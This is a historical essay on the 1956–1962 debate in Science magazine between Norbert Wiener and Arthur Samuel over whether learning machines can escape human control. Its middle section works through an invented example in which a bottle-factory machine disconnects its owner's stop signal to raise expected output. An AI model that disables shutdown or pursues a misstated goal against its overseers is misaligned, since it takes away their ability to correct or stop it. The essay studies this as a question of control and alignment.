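# The Debate on Automation in Science Magazine under Graham DuShane, 1956 to 1962

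## The magazine and its concern with scientists' responsibility

In May 1960 *Science*, the weekly magazine of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), printed an article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He warned that learning machines, computers whose programs use past results to change how they choose actions, could escape effective human control. In September the magazine printed a refutation by Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers-learning program had been Wiener's main example.

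Graham DuShane, a biologist who had worked on the origin of pigment cells in amphibian embryos, came from Stanford to edit *Science* in 1956 and stayed until 1962. The magazine was a membership journal owned by the members of the association that published it. In its masthead of 14 October, AAAS (1960) listed Joseph Turner and Robert Ormes as DuShane's assistant editors and, above all three, Dael Wolfle, the association's executive officer.

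In an advertisement for the magazine that December, AAAS (1958) promised editorials by staff and guests, long articles, news, book reviews, letters, and brief technical reports by investigators on their new findings. The articles were to review the state of knowledge in the physical, biological and behavioral sciences and to discuss science in government, public affairs and education. A piece on the moral consequences of automation could therefore appear alongside scientific surveys and research reports without special justification. A subscription cost $8.50 a year, the same as membership, which included the magazine.

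*Science* changed its look in 1959. In February it was still printed in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, with the table of contents at the front and a news section called "News of Science". By the issue of 8 January 1960 (AAAS, 1960), the cover had a magnified picture of a nickel-iron alloy film, and the news section had become "Science in the News". This section covered politics as readily as laboratory work. In October 1960, a month after Samuel's reply, AAAS ran a news story on disarmament and conceded in the headline that American proposals had less appeal than Soviet ones.

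DuShane wanted to know what readers made of all this. Letters were a poor guide, he thought, since indignant people write more often than contented ones, so he sent a questionnaire to about 6,200 of the magazine's 62,000 subscribers. More than 3,500 answered, and over 2,000 of them added comments. He gave the results on his editorial page on 3 June 1960, four weeks after Wiener's article:

| What readers reported | Share |
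|---|---|
| Usually read the editorials | 83% |
| Usually read the articles | 78% |
| Usually read the book reviews | 67% |
| Usually read the technical reports | 63% |
| Spend an hour a week on the magazine, on average | 53% |
| Pass their copy to at least one other reader | 52% |

From the last figure, DuShane estimated that at least 130,000 people read the magazine, not counting library readers. This implies that each passed-on copy reached about two more people. If those people read as the subscribers did, about 100,000 usually read the articles. That number is probably too high, because a little over two-fifths of the people he asked never replied, and keen readers are more likely to fill in forms. Even so, Wiener and Samuel were addressing a large part of American science, well beyond the few hundred people who then worked on learning programs.

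It is not known what DuShane thought of automation, or whether he asked Samuel for a reply or simply accepted one. The natural place to look for his opinion of the quarrel is the editorial page, the most widely read part of the magazine, but the editorials of the time dealt a good deal with schools and colleges. One of February 1959, on the dispute over the American high school, reviewed the critics' charges, answered that "the indictment is too simply drawn", and argued for the comprehensive school. Wiener's article began as a lecture at the AAAS meeting in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* regularly made articles out of talks from the annual meeting, and a Chicago sociologist's address on population and world politics, from the same meeting, led the issue of 3 June.

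### What "automation" meant

Both men put the word "automation" in their titles. In 1960 it meant using machines that control themselves, including computers, to run factories, offices and weapons. Delmar Harder, an executive at Ford, had popularized the word in the late 1940s for equipment that moved engine parts from one machine tool to the next without anyone handling them. A dozen years later people applied it to oil refineries, check sorting at banks, and the Air Force's SAGE system, in which computers combined radar reports and directed interceptors toward approaching bombers.

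What lets a machine control itself is feedback, the use of information about the results of an action to correct the next action. A thermostat is the standard example. Suppose a room stands at 60 degrees and the owner wants 68. A controller measures the gap of 8 degrees and makes a correction in proportion to it. If it corrects half the gap at each step, the room goes to 64, then 66, then 67, and settles. If it corrects two and a half times the gap, the room goes to 80, then 50, then 95, and each swing is wider than the one before. In general, with a target *T*, a present value *x* and a correction of *k* times the gap, the gap after one step is

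(*T* − *x*) × (1 − *k*).

The error shrinks when *k* is between 0 and 2 and grows when *k* is above 2. So a machine with a correct target, a working thermometer and an honest builder can still go out of control because its corrections are too strong. Delay makes this worse because a controller that acts on old measurements keeps correcting an error that has already gone.

Wiener had worked on such problems during the Second World War, when he tried to predict the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. He noticed that a badly adjusted gun mount and a patient with certain brain injuries overshoot in much the same way, and concluded that one body of theory could treat both. He coined the name cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman, for the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and published a book under that title in 1948.

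A program is the list of instructions that a computer follows. The computers of 1960 kept these instructions in the same memory as the numbers they worked on, so one part of a program could change the values that another part used. Samuel's checkers player depended on this. The programmer fixed the procedure for adjusting its play, and the games the machine played then determined the adjustments. Samuel and Wiener disagreed about how far the programmer of such a machine decides what it does.

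The wider American public was arguing instead about jobs. Optimists expected automation to take over dull and dangerous work, raise output per worker and allow shorter hours. Others feared that owners would keep the gains while workers were laid off. At hearings held by a subcommittee of Congress in October 1955, Walter Reuther, the president of the automobile workers' union, welcomed the machines but demanded that workers share in the gains. Recessions heightened the fear of layoffs, and unemployment rose above 7 percent in 1958 and again in 1961. In October 1960 the longshoremen's union on the Pacific docks agreed to let employers bring in labor-saving equipment if they paid about $5 million a year into a fund for guaranteed wages and early retirement. President Kennedy told reporters in February 1962 that keeping people employed while automation replaced workers was the great domestic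 challenge of the decade.

Some of the people who built the programs expected far more of them than the unions did. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, predicted in 1960 that by 1985 machines would be technically able to do any work a person could do. He still expected full employment, on the economic argument that it pays to use people wherever their disadvantage against the machine is smallest. Neither Simon's forecast nor Reuther's demand raised much doubt that the machines would do what their owners wanted. Wiener's article was about that doubt, and it reached *Science* through a different argument, about what scientists owe the public.

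### What scientists owed the public

That argument had begun with the atomic bomb. *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts how guilt and anger over the weapon brought scientists together after the war. They formed a federation to press their views on atomic policy and started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1950 a smaller group joined a pacifist society for social responsibility. Wiener acted on his own, refusing in 1946 to supply a copy of one of his papers that bore on guided missiles.

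The AAAS took up the subject later and more cautiously. At the 1955 annual meeting, its Council, the large body that represented the member societies, set up a committee of five to study the state of American science and its relation to social forces. Physics Today's *The Social Aspects of Science* names the chairman as Ward Pigman, a professor of biochemistry at the University of Alabama Medical Center. The committee sent the Council a provisional report before the December 1956 meeting in New York, and *Science* printed it in January 1957.

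The committee argued that economic, political and social life had come to depend on science, yet science had "failed to attain its appropriate place in the management of public affairs". Research had grown very fast but unevenly, because military and industrial demand pulled money and people toward applied work while basic research lagged. New techniques were also creating hazards, including radioactive fallout, that nobody had properly studied before the techniques came into use. The committee considered the situation a crisis and held that science and society were now so entangled that scientific societies had to rethink their traditional habits. It asked only for a full debate and for scientists, through bodies such as the AAAS, to take up the social effects of their work as a regular part of their business.

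The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, the lobby that had grown out of the postwar movement, remarked that the report's general tenor would surprise few members, since the crisis had been at the center of Federation policy for ten years. The Federation considered the report significant because it came from the AAAS. That seems right. A group founded to campaign on atomic policy was bound to think that scientists should enter public affairs, whereas the AAAS spoke for botanists, chemists and psychologists who had joined for other reasons. The AAAS Council accepted the report as a preliminary document, so its acceptance does not show that the whole membership agreed with it.

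The AAAS then set up a standing Committee on Science in the Promotion of Human Welfare (the Welfare Committee). Barry Commoner, a plant physiologist at Washington University in St. Louis who had also served under Pigman, chaired it. Wiener based his article on a lecture he gave to this committee. *Science* published the committee's statement, "Science and Human Welfare", in July 1960, between Wiener's article and Samuel's answer.

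Commoner and his colleagues tried to define a scientist's responsibility. They started from the premise that in a democracy the citizens decide how to use scientific knowledge. Citizens cannot decide sensibly unless they know the likely effects of each policy, and on many questions only scientists can supply that information. If scientists wait for a government to ask, the public hears only what the government finds convenient. The committee concluded that the scientific community should, on its own initiative, point out the public issues that arise from science and then give everyone the facts and estimates needed to judge between the alternatives.

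The committee gave scientists no authority over public decisions, only a duty to see that other people could make them. Commoner knew this best from the case of fallout, having helped found a citizens' information committee on it in St. Louis in 1958. A geneticist can estimate how many children a series of bomb tests will harm, but has one vote, like anybody else, on whether the tests are worth that harm.

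This division of labor is attractive, and it answers the complaint that politically active scientists want to rule. It is weakest where scientists disagree about the facts. When the chemist Linus Pauling and the physicist Edward Teller debated fallout on television in 1958, a viewer without training could hardly tell who was right about the biology. The same problem arose with automation in 1960. Wiener did what the committee asked and warned the public of a danger before it arrived, but the person best placed to check his example replied that the danger did not exist. Readers of *Science* had two expert statements and no estimate that both experts would accept.

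In an address to the AAAS meeting in New York in December 1960, C. P. Snow asked scientists to do more than provide information. *Science* printed it on 27 January 1961 as "The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science". Snow was an English novelist who had trained as a physicist and had placed scientists in government work during the war. His lecture on "the two cultures", the literary and the scientific, had made him famous in 1959.

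Snow rejected the doctrine that scientists make the tools and it is up to the rest of the world to decide how to use them, which he thought scientists had invented for their own comfort. He replied that science has a moral element built into it. People who do not care whether a statement is true cannot do science, and caring about truth is already a moral commitment, one that scientific practice enforces by exposing errors. This shows only that scientists have a professional ethic. To show that they also have public duties, Snow added that they know things other people do not. They knew in 1960 how many countries would soon be able to build nuclear weapons, and that the means existed to relieve most of the world's hunger and disease. Anyone who knows such things, he argued, is obliged to say them, and this obligation differs in kind from the ordinary duties of a citizen.

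Snow also saw an obstacle in the growing number of scientists who worked for governments and armed services. He thought a soldier's virtue was to obey, while a scientist's was to question and, where necessary, to rebel. He did not think all rebellion was good, and he considered loyalty a virtue, but he warned that loyalty easily becomes conformity, which timid and ambitious people can hide behind. The Welfare Committee had described a scientist who presents the evidence and then steps back, but Snow thought a scientist might also have to refuse an order.

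Snow applied the argument to nuclear weapons. He granted that an agreement to limit them carried risks, but said that without one, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years at most, through accident, folly or madness. No nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in war in those ten years. Scientists' duty to speak never depended on the forecast, so its failure does not affect that duty. But Snow had offered the forecast as the sort of thing scientists know, when it was a guess about politics and human error, on which a physicist's training gives little help.

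## Wiener's case that learning machines can escape control

Wiener had spoken out a year before Snow told scientists to do so. He gave his lecture on 27 December 1959, and the article based on it, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), appeared on 6 May 1960. Unlike Snow, Wiener gave no date for his catastrophe. His argument takes up barely four pages and is not in the clearest order, moving from games to war to fairy tales and often returning to the speed of machines. A line under the title about "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers" covers two of his dangers, speed and the loss of understanding. The article is now better known for the third, that people may give a machine the wrong purpose.

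### What comes out of a machine

Wiener began by rejecting entirely the belief of "the man in the street" that machines cannot be original because nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in. Many people also concluded from this that a machine must remain under human control, with people able to step in at any moment and change what it does.

Wiener denied that machines lack originality, but his warning that they can escape control does not depend on that denial. Even if no machine ever has a new idea, some may still do harm before anyone can stop them. Similarly, someone who lights a fuse supplies everything the explosion needs but cannot then stop it.

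The English novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the nineteenth century that machines might rule mankind, and people who trusted the old slogan dismissed him. Wiener granted that the machines of Butler's day were much less dangerous, because they supplied only power. But machines in 1960 had "a certain degree of thinking and communication", so assumptions that seemed obvious a generation earlier no longer held.

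Wiener argues that machines already "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which may make them both effective and dangerous. The word "some" keeps the claim modest. A computer is faster and more precise than a person over a limited range of work, so it can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent.

Wiener then conceded that people may well be able, in principle, to eventually understand the behavior of any machine they can build. But the machine may finish its task in an hour, while its builders may need a year, or several generations, to work out what it did. Their criticism would then be correct but too late to be useful. To prevent a disaster, he argued, people have to understand what the machine is doing as fast as it does it.

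He compared this to driving. A car at 60 miles an hour covers 88 feet a second, and a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 132 feet before touching the brake. If there is a wall 100 feet ahead, it makes no difference that the brakes are good and that the driver knows all about walls. Wiener gave no formula, but his condition for effective control comes to

*i* + *u* + *a* < *h*,

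where *i* is the time that information takes to reach a person, *u* the time the person needs to understand it, *a* the time needed to act, and *h* the time before the harm becomes irreversible. A fast machine makes *h* small. A machine that its operators do not understand makes *u* large.

### Levels of play

Wiener used games such as checkers and chess to show how a machine could become hard to understand. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had described how to play a game perfectly by working out the best reply to every possible move. This gives a complete theory of ticktacktoe, but nobody can follow all the replies in checkers or chess. Wiener thought checkers deserved serious attention because the same is true of war and business.

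Perfect play might not be the best policy, because it assumes a perfect opponent and real opponents have habits. Napoleon beat the Austrians in Italy partly because he knew their general Wurmser was rigid, and Nelson took risks at sea that he would have avoided against officers as experienced as his own. Both relied on the record of past battles, as a good chess player relies on the record of past games. Wiener wanted to know what happens when a machine also relies on such a record.

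The simplest game-playing machine uses a scoring function, a weighted sum of features by which it rates a position. With two features, the lead in pieces *p* and the lead in mobility *m*, the score is

*w*₁ × *p* + *w*₂ × *m*.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the programmer sets the weights at 10 for pieces and 1 for mobility. A capture that gains one piece but loses six points of mobility scores 10 − 6 = 4. A move that gains no piece but adds three points of mobility scores 3. The machine will therefore make the capture every time this position comes up. A human opponent finds such a player rigid, because a trick that has worked once will work again.

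The next kind of machine stops playing from time to time and reviews its past games to find which weights would have corresponded most closely to winning. If the review lowers the first weight from 10 to 6, the capture scores 0, the quiet move still scores 3, and the machine plays the quiet move. The programmer chose the features and wrote the review procedure, but nobody specified a preference for the quiet move. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, the philosopher Bynum distinguishes two senses of learning. A machine may use information about its past activity to adjust what it does next, or information about how well its program has worked to change the program.

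A machine can also change the method by which it revises its play. If it studies its last thousand games, it will adapt slowly when its opponents change their style, but if it studies only its last twenty, it will give too much weight to lucky results. A third procedure could compare the two methods and set how many past games to use. Wiener described how human chess players make this judgment, discounting old games as theory advances but sometimes foreseeing that an old style will soon be useful again. He saw no definite limit to how many such levels engineers could build into a machine, although in 1960 they had only begun on the second.

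He compared the levels to Bertrand Russell's logical types. Russell had separated classes of things, classes of classes, and so on, and ruled out statements about all the levels at once because they can produce paradoxes. For example, a barber who shaves exactly those people who do not shave themselves can neither shave himself nor leave himself unshaved. Wiener thought it was similarly futile to look for a policy that is best at every level. The comparison is loose, because a program with many levels of policy involves no contradiction and only needs more games to learn from. The levels matter for control because the programmer writes only the highest one, and the machine learns those below it from experience.

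This was still speculation in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener's popular book on cybernetics, where he thought it too early for a chess machine that learned. By 1959 he had a working example in checkers. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the IBM machines could clearly beat the man who had programmed them, and had thus escaped from their maker's "completely effective control". They were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent because they used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one. Wiener proposed a second round of learning for the end of the game, which would take another decision away from the programmer.

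The word "completely" matters in that claim because a programmer who loses at checkers can still switch off the computer. But he can no longer predict what it will do. He can print out every weight in its memory without knowing which move they will produce in a position he has never examined. Wiener held that this kind of programming deprives designers and operators of "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions. In checkers, the programmer may lose a game as a result. Wiener was worried about consequences outside the game, which someone would have to foresee while the machine was still running.

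### Why an off switch is not enough

Wiener answered the common objection that people can always turn the machine off by arguing that human action also depends on feedback, so people can lose control even when they have plenty of power to act. In locomotor ataxia, his example, the muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient falls because the muscles and tendons no longer signal the body's position.

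He had described such a patient more fully in *Cybernetics* (1948). The man watches his legs as he walks, because sight is the main sense he has left for telling where they are, and he cannot stand when blindfolded. In the same chapter, Wiener compared this to a railroad signalman pulling a lever. The switch may have frozen or snow may have bent the signal arm, so railroads connect each switch and signal to an indicator in the tower that shows the signalman what has actually happened. Without such an indicator, the operator of an off switch cannot tell whether it has worked, just as the patient cannot feel where his healthy legs are.

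Wiener applied this to a machine that runs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose the factory makes 1,000,000 bottles a month at 5 cents each and sells them all at 7 cents. Then a large dairy changes to cartons, and sales fall to 600,000. The factory still spends $50,000 a month but takes in only $42,000, so it loses $8,000 a month while 400,000 unsold bottles go into the warehouse. Output, the only measure built into the machine, is as high as ever. The owner has $40,000 in the bank and receives sales accounts twice a year, so his money runs out at the end of the fifth month, a month before the next accounts arrive.

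| Arrangement (invented figures) | Unsold bottles after six months | Result over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Machine maximizes output; owner sees sales after six months | 2,400,000 | $48,000 loss, money gone after five months |
| Machine maximizes output; owner sees sales after one month and cuts output to match | 400,000 | $52,000 gain |
| Machine matches output to sales from the start | 0 | $72,000 gain |

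The owner in the first row fully understands the machine and can switch it off. He goes bankrupt because its aim is wrong and he finds out too late. Either a better aim or earlier news would have saved him.

Just before the factory example, Wiener mentioned the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water. The boy can see the flood rising but does not know the spell that stops it, and if he had to look it up in his master's library, he might drown before he found it. The factory owner, by contrast, has the means to intervene but does not learn that he needs to until it is too late.

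### The war game, the slave and the wishes

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war, and he suspected that automatic machines without the power to learn were already being used for this. A learning machine could not be trained on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. The weapons would also change before the record was long enough to use. The machine would therefore have to learn from war games, as staff officers do, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning them.

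Suppose the rules, again invented, award three points for each enemy city destroyed and subtract one for each city lost. Destroying 20 enemy cities while losing 50 scores 60 − 50 = 10, and keeping the peace scores 0. A machine that learns well will choose the first policy, and more practice will only make it better at carrying it out. Wiener called this a "nominal victory on points" and warned that the country could lose everything it cared about, including its survival. This could happen even with intelligent designers, because a war game must reduce a nation's interests to a score, and anything they leave out of the score has no effect on training.

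Wiener then argued that slavery, apart from its cruelty, contradicts itself, because the master wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined that clever Greek philosophers enslaved in Rome must often have dominated their duller owners. He concluded that as machines operate at a higher level, the catastrophe Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer". The historian Hong (2004) overstates this in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, summarizing it as a claim that the domination Butler imagined had become a reality. Wiener thought the human brain was still far better than any machine at the higher levels of logic. He expected it to keep some advantage for a long time, though the level at which it did so might keep rising.

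The slave is the weakest of Wiener's comparisons, because a Greek philosopher had wishes of his own before anyone bought him and a checkers program has none. But part of the comparison does not depend on wishes. A master uses an intelligent slave for decisions that he cannot make or has no time to make. He would lose that benefit if he checked each decision, but unless he does, the slave is running the household, even if the slave wants only to please him. Butler's catastrophe could therefore come about through dependence, without a revolt.

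Wiener took his last group of examples from stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 on a charm that grants three wishes. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The father wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses the third wish to send it away. The charm delivers exactly what he asked for. Wiener had been making this point for ten years. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an unpublished essay he wrote for the *New York Times* in 1949, predicting that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to have asked.

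Wiener concluded from the stories that when two agencies foreign to each other work toward a common purpose, and one has told the other only part of that purpose, the results will be unsatisfactory. A human assistant who hears "get me £200" knows that the father would not trade his son for it, but a machine has only what someone has told it.

Wiener's next sentence is the one people remember from the article. If we use a machine that we cannot interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to have the data in time to intervene, he writes, then the purpose we give it had better be "the purpose which we really desire". A rough statement of the purpose is enough for a machine that people can watch and correct. The less they can correct it, the more exactly they must state the purpose at the start, and with the war machine they would have to get it right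 the first time.

Recent writers on artificial intelligence treat the sentence as an early statement of the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a machine aims that match what people want. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes it in full. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, leave out the words about fast and irrevocable action, which were Wiener's reason for thinking the matter urgent. The shortened version is still a good warning about purposes.

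### Speed, understanding, purpose and will

Wiener discussed the dangers of speed, loss of understanding and wrong purpose together, but they are easier to judge separately. Speed alone can cause harm. A factory press may crush a hand before anyone reaches the switch, even if its builders understand every part of it and gave it the right job. Loss of understanding does not require speed, since a machine that played chess by mail at one move a week could still baffle its programmer. In the bottle factory example, harm requires only that the machine has the wrong purpose and the owner learns of it late.

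The dangers are worse together because each removes a remedy for the others. With enough time, people can study a machine they do not understand. If they understand it, they may notice that its purpose is wrong before it does much damage. If its purpose is right, they have less need to interfere. The war machine presents all three dangers, so none of these remedies is available.

None of the three requires a machine with a will. Speed concerns how long things take, understanding is something people have or lack, and a wrong purpose does harm precisely because the machine carries it out exactly as given. Wiener's word "purpose" did not imply desire either. In a 1943 paper, he and two colleagues had defined it in terms of feedback. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that they thought of purposeful behavior as action by which a system reduces the gap between the present state of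 affairs and a goal. A torpedo that homes on a ship has a purpose in this sense, without any desire to hit it.

Two of Wiener's images, the slave and the genie of the *Arabian Nights*, do suggest a machine with a will. The genie comes out of his bottle determined to kill the fisherman who freed him. Wiener listed him among tales of literal-minded magic, but he doesn't belong there because he has plans of his own. Wiener had been more careful in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he likened a machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw and a learning machine to the genie, because nothing obliges a learning machine to decide as its owners would have. He also wrote there that machines were far too crude to take control of humanity independently, and that the real danger was that some people would use them against others. By 1960 he put more weight on the danger from the machines themselves,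 but his argument does not need the genie. The image was unfortunate because it allowed a critic to answer that machines have no wills without addressing the war game.

### The scientist and the slow process of science

In the article's closing section, "Time Scales", Wiener observed that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together at very different speeds, whichever is faster. A person is the slower partner when working with a computer, but a scientist is the faster partner in science, which Wiener regarded as a long process of control and communication through which mankind comes to understand and govern matter. Fifty years in that process are like a day in a person's life.

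An individual scientist therefore has the same difficulty as the factory owner. He believes that his work serves human ends, but the reports that would confirm or refute this may arrive after his death. The chemist Thomas Midgley helped to develop a safe refrigerant in 1928 and died in 1944. Other chemists first warned that such compounds could destroy the ozone layer in 1974, thirty years after his death.

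Wiener asked scientists to keep re-examining their belief that their work does good, although they can do this only in part. He also asked them to try to imagine, before people adopt a new power, where its full use would lead. He did not ask anyone to stop doing research, and he accepted the scientist's creed that incomplete knowledge is better than none. But he denied that this creed, which is about knowing, justifies the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

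Wiener went beyond the Welfare Committee, where Commoner and his colleagues asked scientists for facts and estimates, by wanting scientists to think about uses for which no facts yet existed. He had reached this view from his own experience. His 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), describes his decision to move from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity" about what the new machines could do.

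Later readers have taken less interest in this part. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, reproduces the passages on the war game, the apprentice and the slave because they resemble present worries about artificial intelligence, but it quotes nothing from "Time Scales". The omission is understandable, because Wiener's advice is hard to follow. He called the forward glance "difficult, exacting, and only limitedly achievable", and he gave no rule for deciding when a forecast is good enough to justify holding back an invention.

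## Samuel's refutation and the other replies

Wiener had opened his article by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 that the belief was correct. He reused Wiener's title and added the words "A Refutation".

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* abridges the core of the reply. Samuel denied that a machine is a genie, works by magic or has a will. Apart from an infrequent malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". A learning machine may appear to have intentions, but he argued that the programmer either specified them in advance or specified the rules by which the machine derived them from the programmer's own. A more advanced machine might rewrite those rules, but only after someone had told it how. Samuel concluded that a machine can carry out human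 wishes indefinitely without ever acquiring a will of its own. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

Part of Samuel's argument was more than a century old. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, but could not originate anything. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, answered in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. Samuel added the account of subsidiary intentions, which extended Lovelace's claim to machines that learn.

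### What the programmer puts in

A programmer who doesn't know the millionth prime number, 15,485,863, can write a program of a dozen lines that finds it. The definition of a prime and the search method he puts in determine the answer with certainty. Wiener was worried about what people know beforehand. Samuel's slogan is true if it means that the program and its data determine the output, but false if it means that somebody knew the output beforehand.

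The exception for malfunctions also leaves out ordinary programming errors, in which the machine works perfectly but the instructions are wrong. In July 1962 a missing symbol in the guidance equations helped to send the rocket carrying Mariner 1, a probe bound for Venus, off course, and a safety officer destroyed it. Somebody had put that error in without intending to. Samuel argues as though instructions and intentions were the same thing, but programmers often find that they differ.

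Subsidiary intentions are the most useful idea in his reply, and they make the trouble worse. Return to Wiener's bottle factory and suppose, with invented figures, that the machine makes 1,000 bottles an hour and has to choose a plan for the next 100 hours. There is one chance in ten that the owner will use the stop signal, which would cost ten hours of production. If the machine leaves the signal connected, its expected output is

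100,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 = 99,000 bottles.

If the machine disconnects the signal, its expected output is 100,000. The programmer told it to choose the plan with the highest expected output, so it disconnects the signal. Preventing the owner from stopping the line then fits Samuel's definition of a subsidiary intention, because it follows from the programmer's aim by the programmer's rule, without any will on the machine's part, even though the programmer did not want it at all.

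Samuel could fairly answer that a machine can do this only if someone has given it the means to disconnect the signal and a way to predict what the owner will do, both of which his checkers player lacked. But this answer depends on what a particular machine can do, whereas he had claimed to settle the matter by showing where a machine's intentions come from.

Samuel was right that a machine must be told how to change its rules before it can change them. Wiener's levels of policy are consistent with this, since the programmer still writes the highest one. But writing the procedure for making changes gives a person less control than Samuel implied. The delegates who drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 specified how later generations could amend it. Americans used that procedure to prohibit alcohol in 1919 and to repeal the prohibition in 1933, though the delegates had intended neither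 amendment.

That leaves a choice between magic and a mechanical human being, and Samuel expected his readers to reject both. But some philosophers had long accepted a version of the mechanical view without giving up the will. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume held that people act freely when they do what they want, whatever caused them to want it. On that view, people can have a will even if their actions have mechanical causes, so a machine might in principle have one too. Herbert Simon made a similar point in a book on management in 1960. He agreed that computers do only what people program them to do, but he denied the usual conclusions because people also think and create by means of a program, which they inherit and which experience then changes.

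Surely no machine of 1960 had a will, but Samuel's reply answers only Wiener's genie example, not his war machine example. If a programmer awards too many points for destroyed cities, the disaster comes from his own instructions. If the machine then acts within seconds, the people trying to stop it face the same problem whoever's intentions it is carrying out. The sentences that Today in Science History quotes from Samuel's reply mention neither speed nor a misstated purpose, though the rest of the article may. They concern the origin of a machine's aims, and a person can regret an aim he gave a machine.

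### Whether machines play chess, and whether people are programs

Other contributors to *Science* argued about the comparison between people and machines, on which the last step of Samuel's argument depends. Mortimer Taube, who ran a company that designed indexing systems for libraries and government agencies, was the most skeptical. In 1960 he denied that a machine restricted to standard pieces plays chess as people do. He argued that if a bishop is missing, two people can put a salt shaker on its square and keep playing, because they understand the game as separate from the objects on the board. A machine that can handle only the standard pieces lacks that understanding. Taube expanded this criticism in his 1961 book, *Computers and Common Sense*, in which he called thinking machines a myth.

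If Taube was right, Wiener could not say that a machine had outplayed its maker in the full sense of the word "play". The danger in Wiener's nuclear example would remain, since a computer could start a war without understanding it. Taube's objection was more awkward for Samuel. Samuel agreed with Taube that machines have no minds, but he had spent years building a machine that, by his own account, learned to play checkers better. Taube's reasoning would put in doubt whether the machine could "learn" or "play" at all.

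Paul Armer, who headed computer research at the RAND Corporation, which worked mainly for the Air Force, replied to skeptics of this kind in "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines". A bibliography reproduced in Ptak (2011) dates the paper to 30 September 1960, two weeks after Samuel's article. Armer thought of intelligence as having many dimensions, and people and machines could rank higher or lower on each. He compared it to flight. An airplane cannot land on a twig, but it can carry more than any bird, and nobody now says that it doesn't really fly. On this view, Taube had found a dimension on which the chess machine scores badly, but that score tells us little about how strong its moves are.

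Armer asked people who thought machine intelligence impossible to tolerate research on it, though he did not expect to convert them. He believed that negative attitudes were inhibiting the research, and he cited Roger MacGowan, another contributor to *Science* in 1960, in support. Like Samuel, he wanted the work to go ahead, but he did not need Samuel's assurance that machines would never be original. He was closer to Wiener in taking seriously what machines might become, but he worried that people would do too little with them, whereas Wiener worried that people would hand over too much.

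In December 1961 *Science* printed "Computer Simulation of Human Thinking" by Simon and his colleague Allen Newell. They proposed that a program can be a theory of how a person thinks. A physicist's equations describe how a system changes from one moment to the next, and a program can do the same for a person working on a problem. The theory is wrong wherever the person's steps differ from those the program predicts.

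Newell and Simon's program, the General Problem Solver, compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference and searched for an action that would reduce it. If it could not take that action yet, it set a subgoal of making the action possible. Newell and Simon gave the example of a father who wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. The car needs a battery, so he has to contact a repair shop to get one. To test the theory, they asked students to think aloud while solving problems in symbolic logic and compared the transcripts with the program's record of its steps. The two matched for long stretches but clearly differed in some places.

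The subgoals are much the same as Samuel's subsidiary intentions, since the program derives them from its main goal by rules that Newell and Simon wrote. But Newell and Simon used the same rules to explain the father's behavior. Samuel had presented the mechanical view of people as a conclusion too absurd to accept, and fifteen months later *Science* published that view, at least for problem solving, as a research program. A match between the program and people on logic exercises is weak evidence about the human will, so it does not refute Samuel, but it does mean that he could no longer treat the point as obvious.

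Newell and Simon's method is also close to what Wiener and his colleagues meant by purpose in 1943. But their theory did not directly help Wiener on the question of control, because it explains how a problem solver reaches its goal and takes the goal as given.

### Neither a myth nor a threat

Samuel (1962) returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence*, written for social scientists. He called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", contradicting both Taube and Wiener. He described it as a serious attempt to find machine methods for problems that people ought to be able to delegate but that still seemed to need human intelligence.

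He distinguished two approaches. Some researchers, including Newell and Simon, wanted a complete understanding of the intellectual processes involved, such as search, planning and learning. Others tried to duplicate what they supposed the brain does by studying networks with random connections. The doctrine that everything in a machine comes from its programmer fits the work on planning fairly well but the random networks less well, because an engineer who leaves the connections to chance does not specify much of what the machine will do.

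Samuel also concluded that artificial intelligence promised to reduce unemployment caused by technology. Wiener, by contrast, wrote in 1963 that such unemployment was no longer conjectural and had become a vital difficulty. The fall in American unemployment from 6.7 percent in 1961 to 3.5 percent in 1969 is not a good test of Samuel's prediction, because very little artificial intelligence was in use in those years, and a large tax cut and the Vietnam War raised the demand for labor.

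### Wiener's restatement

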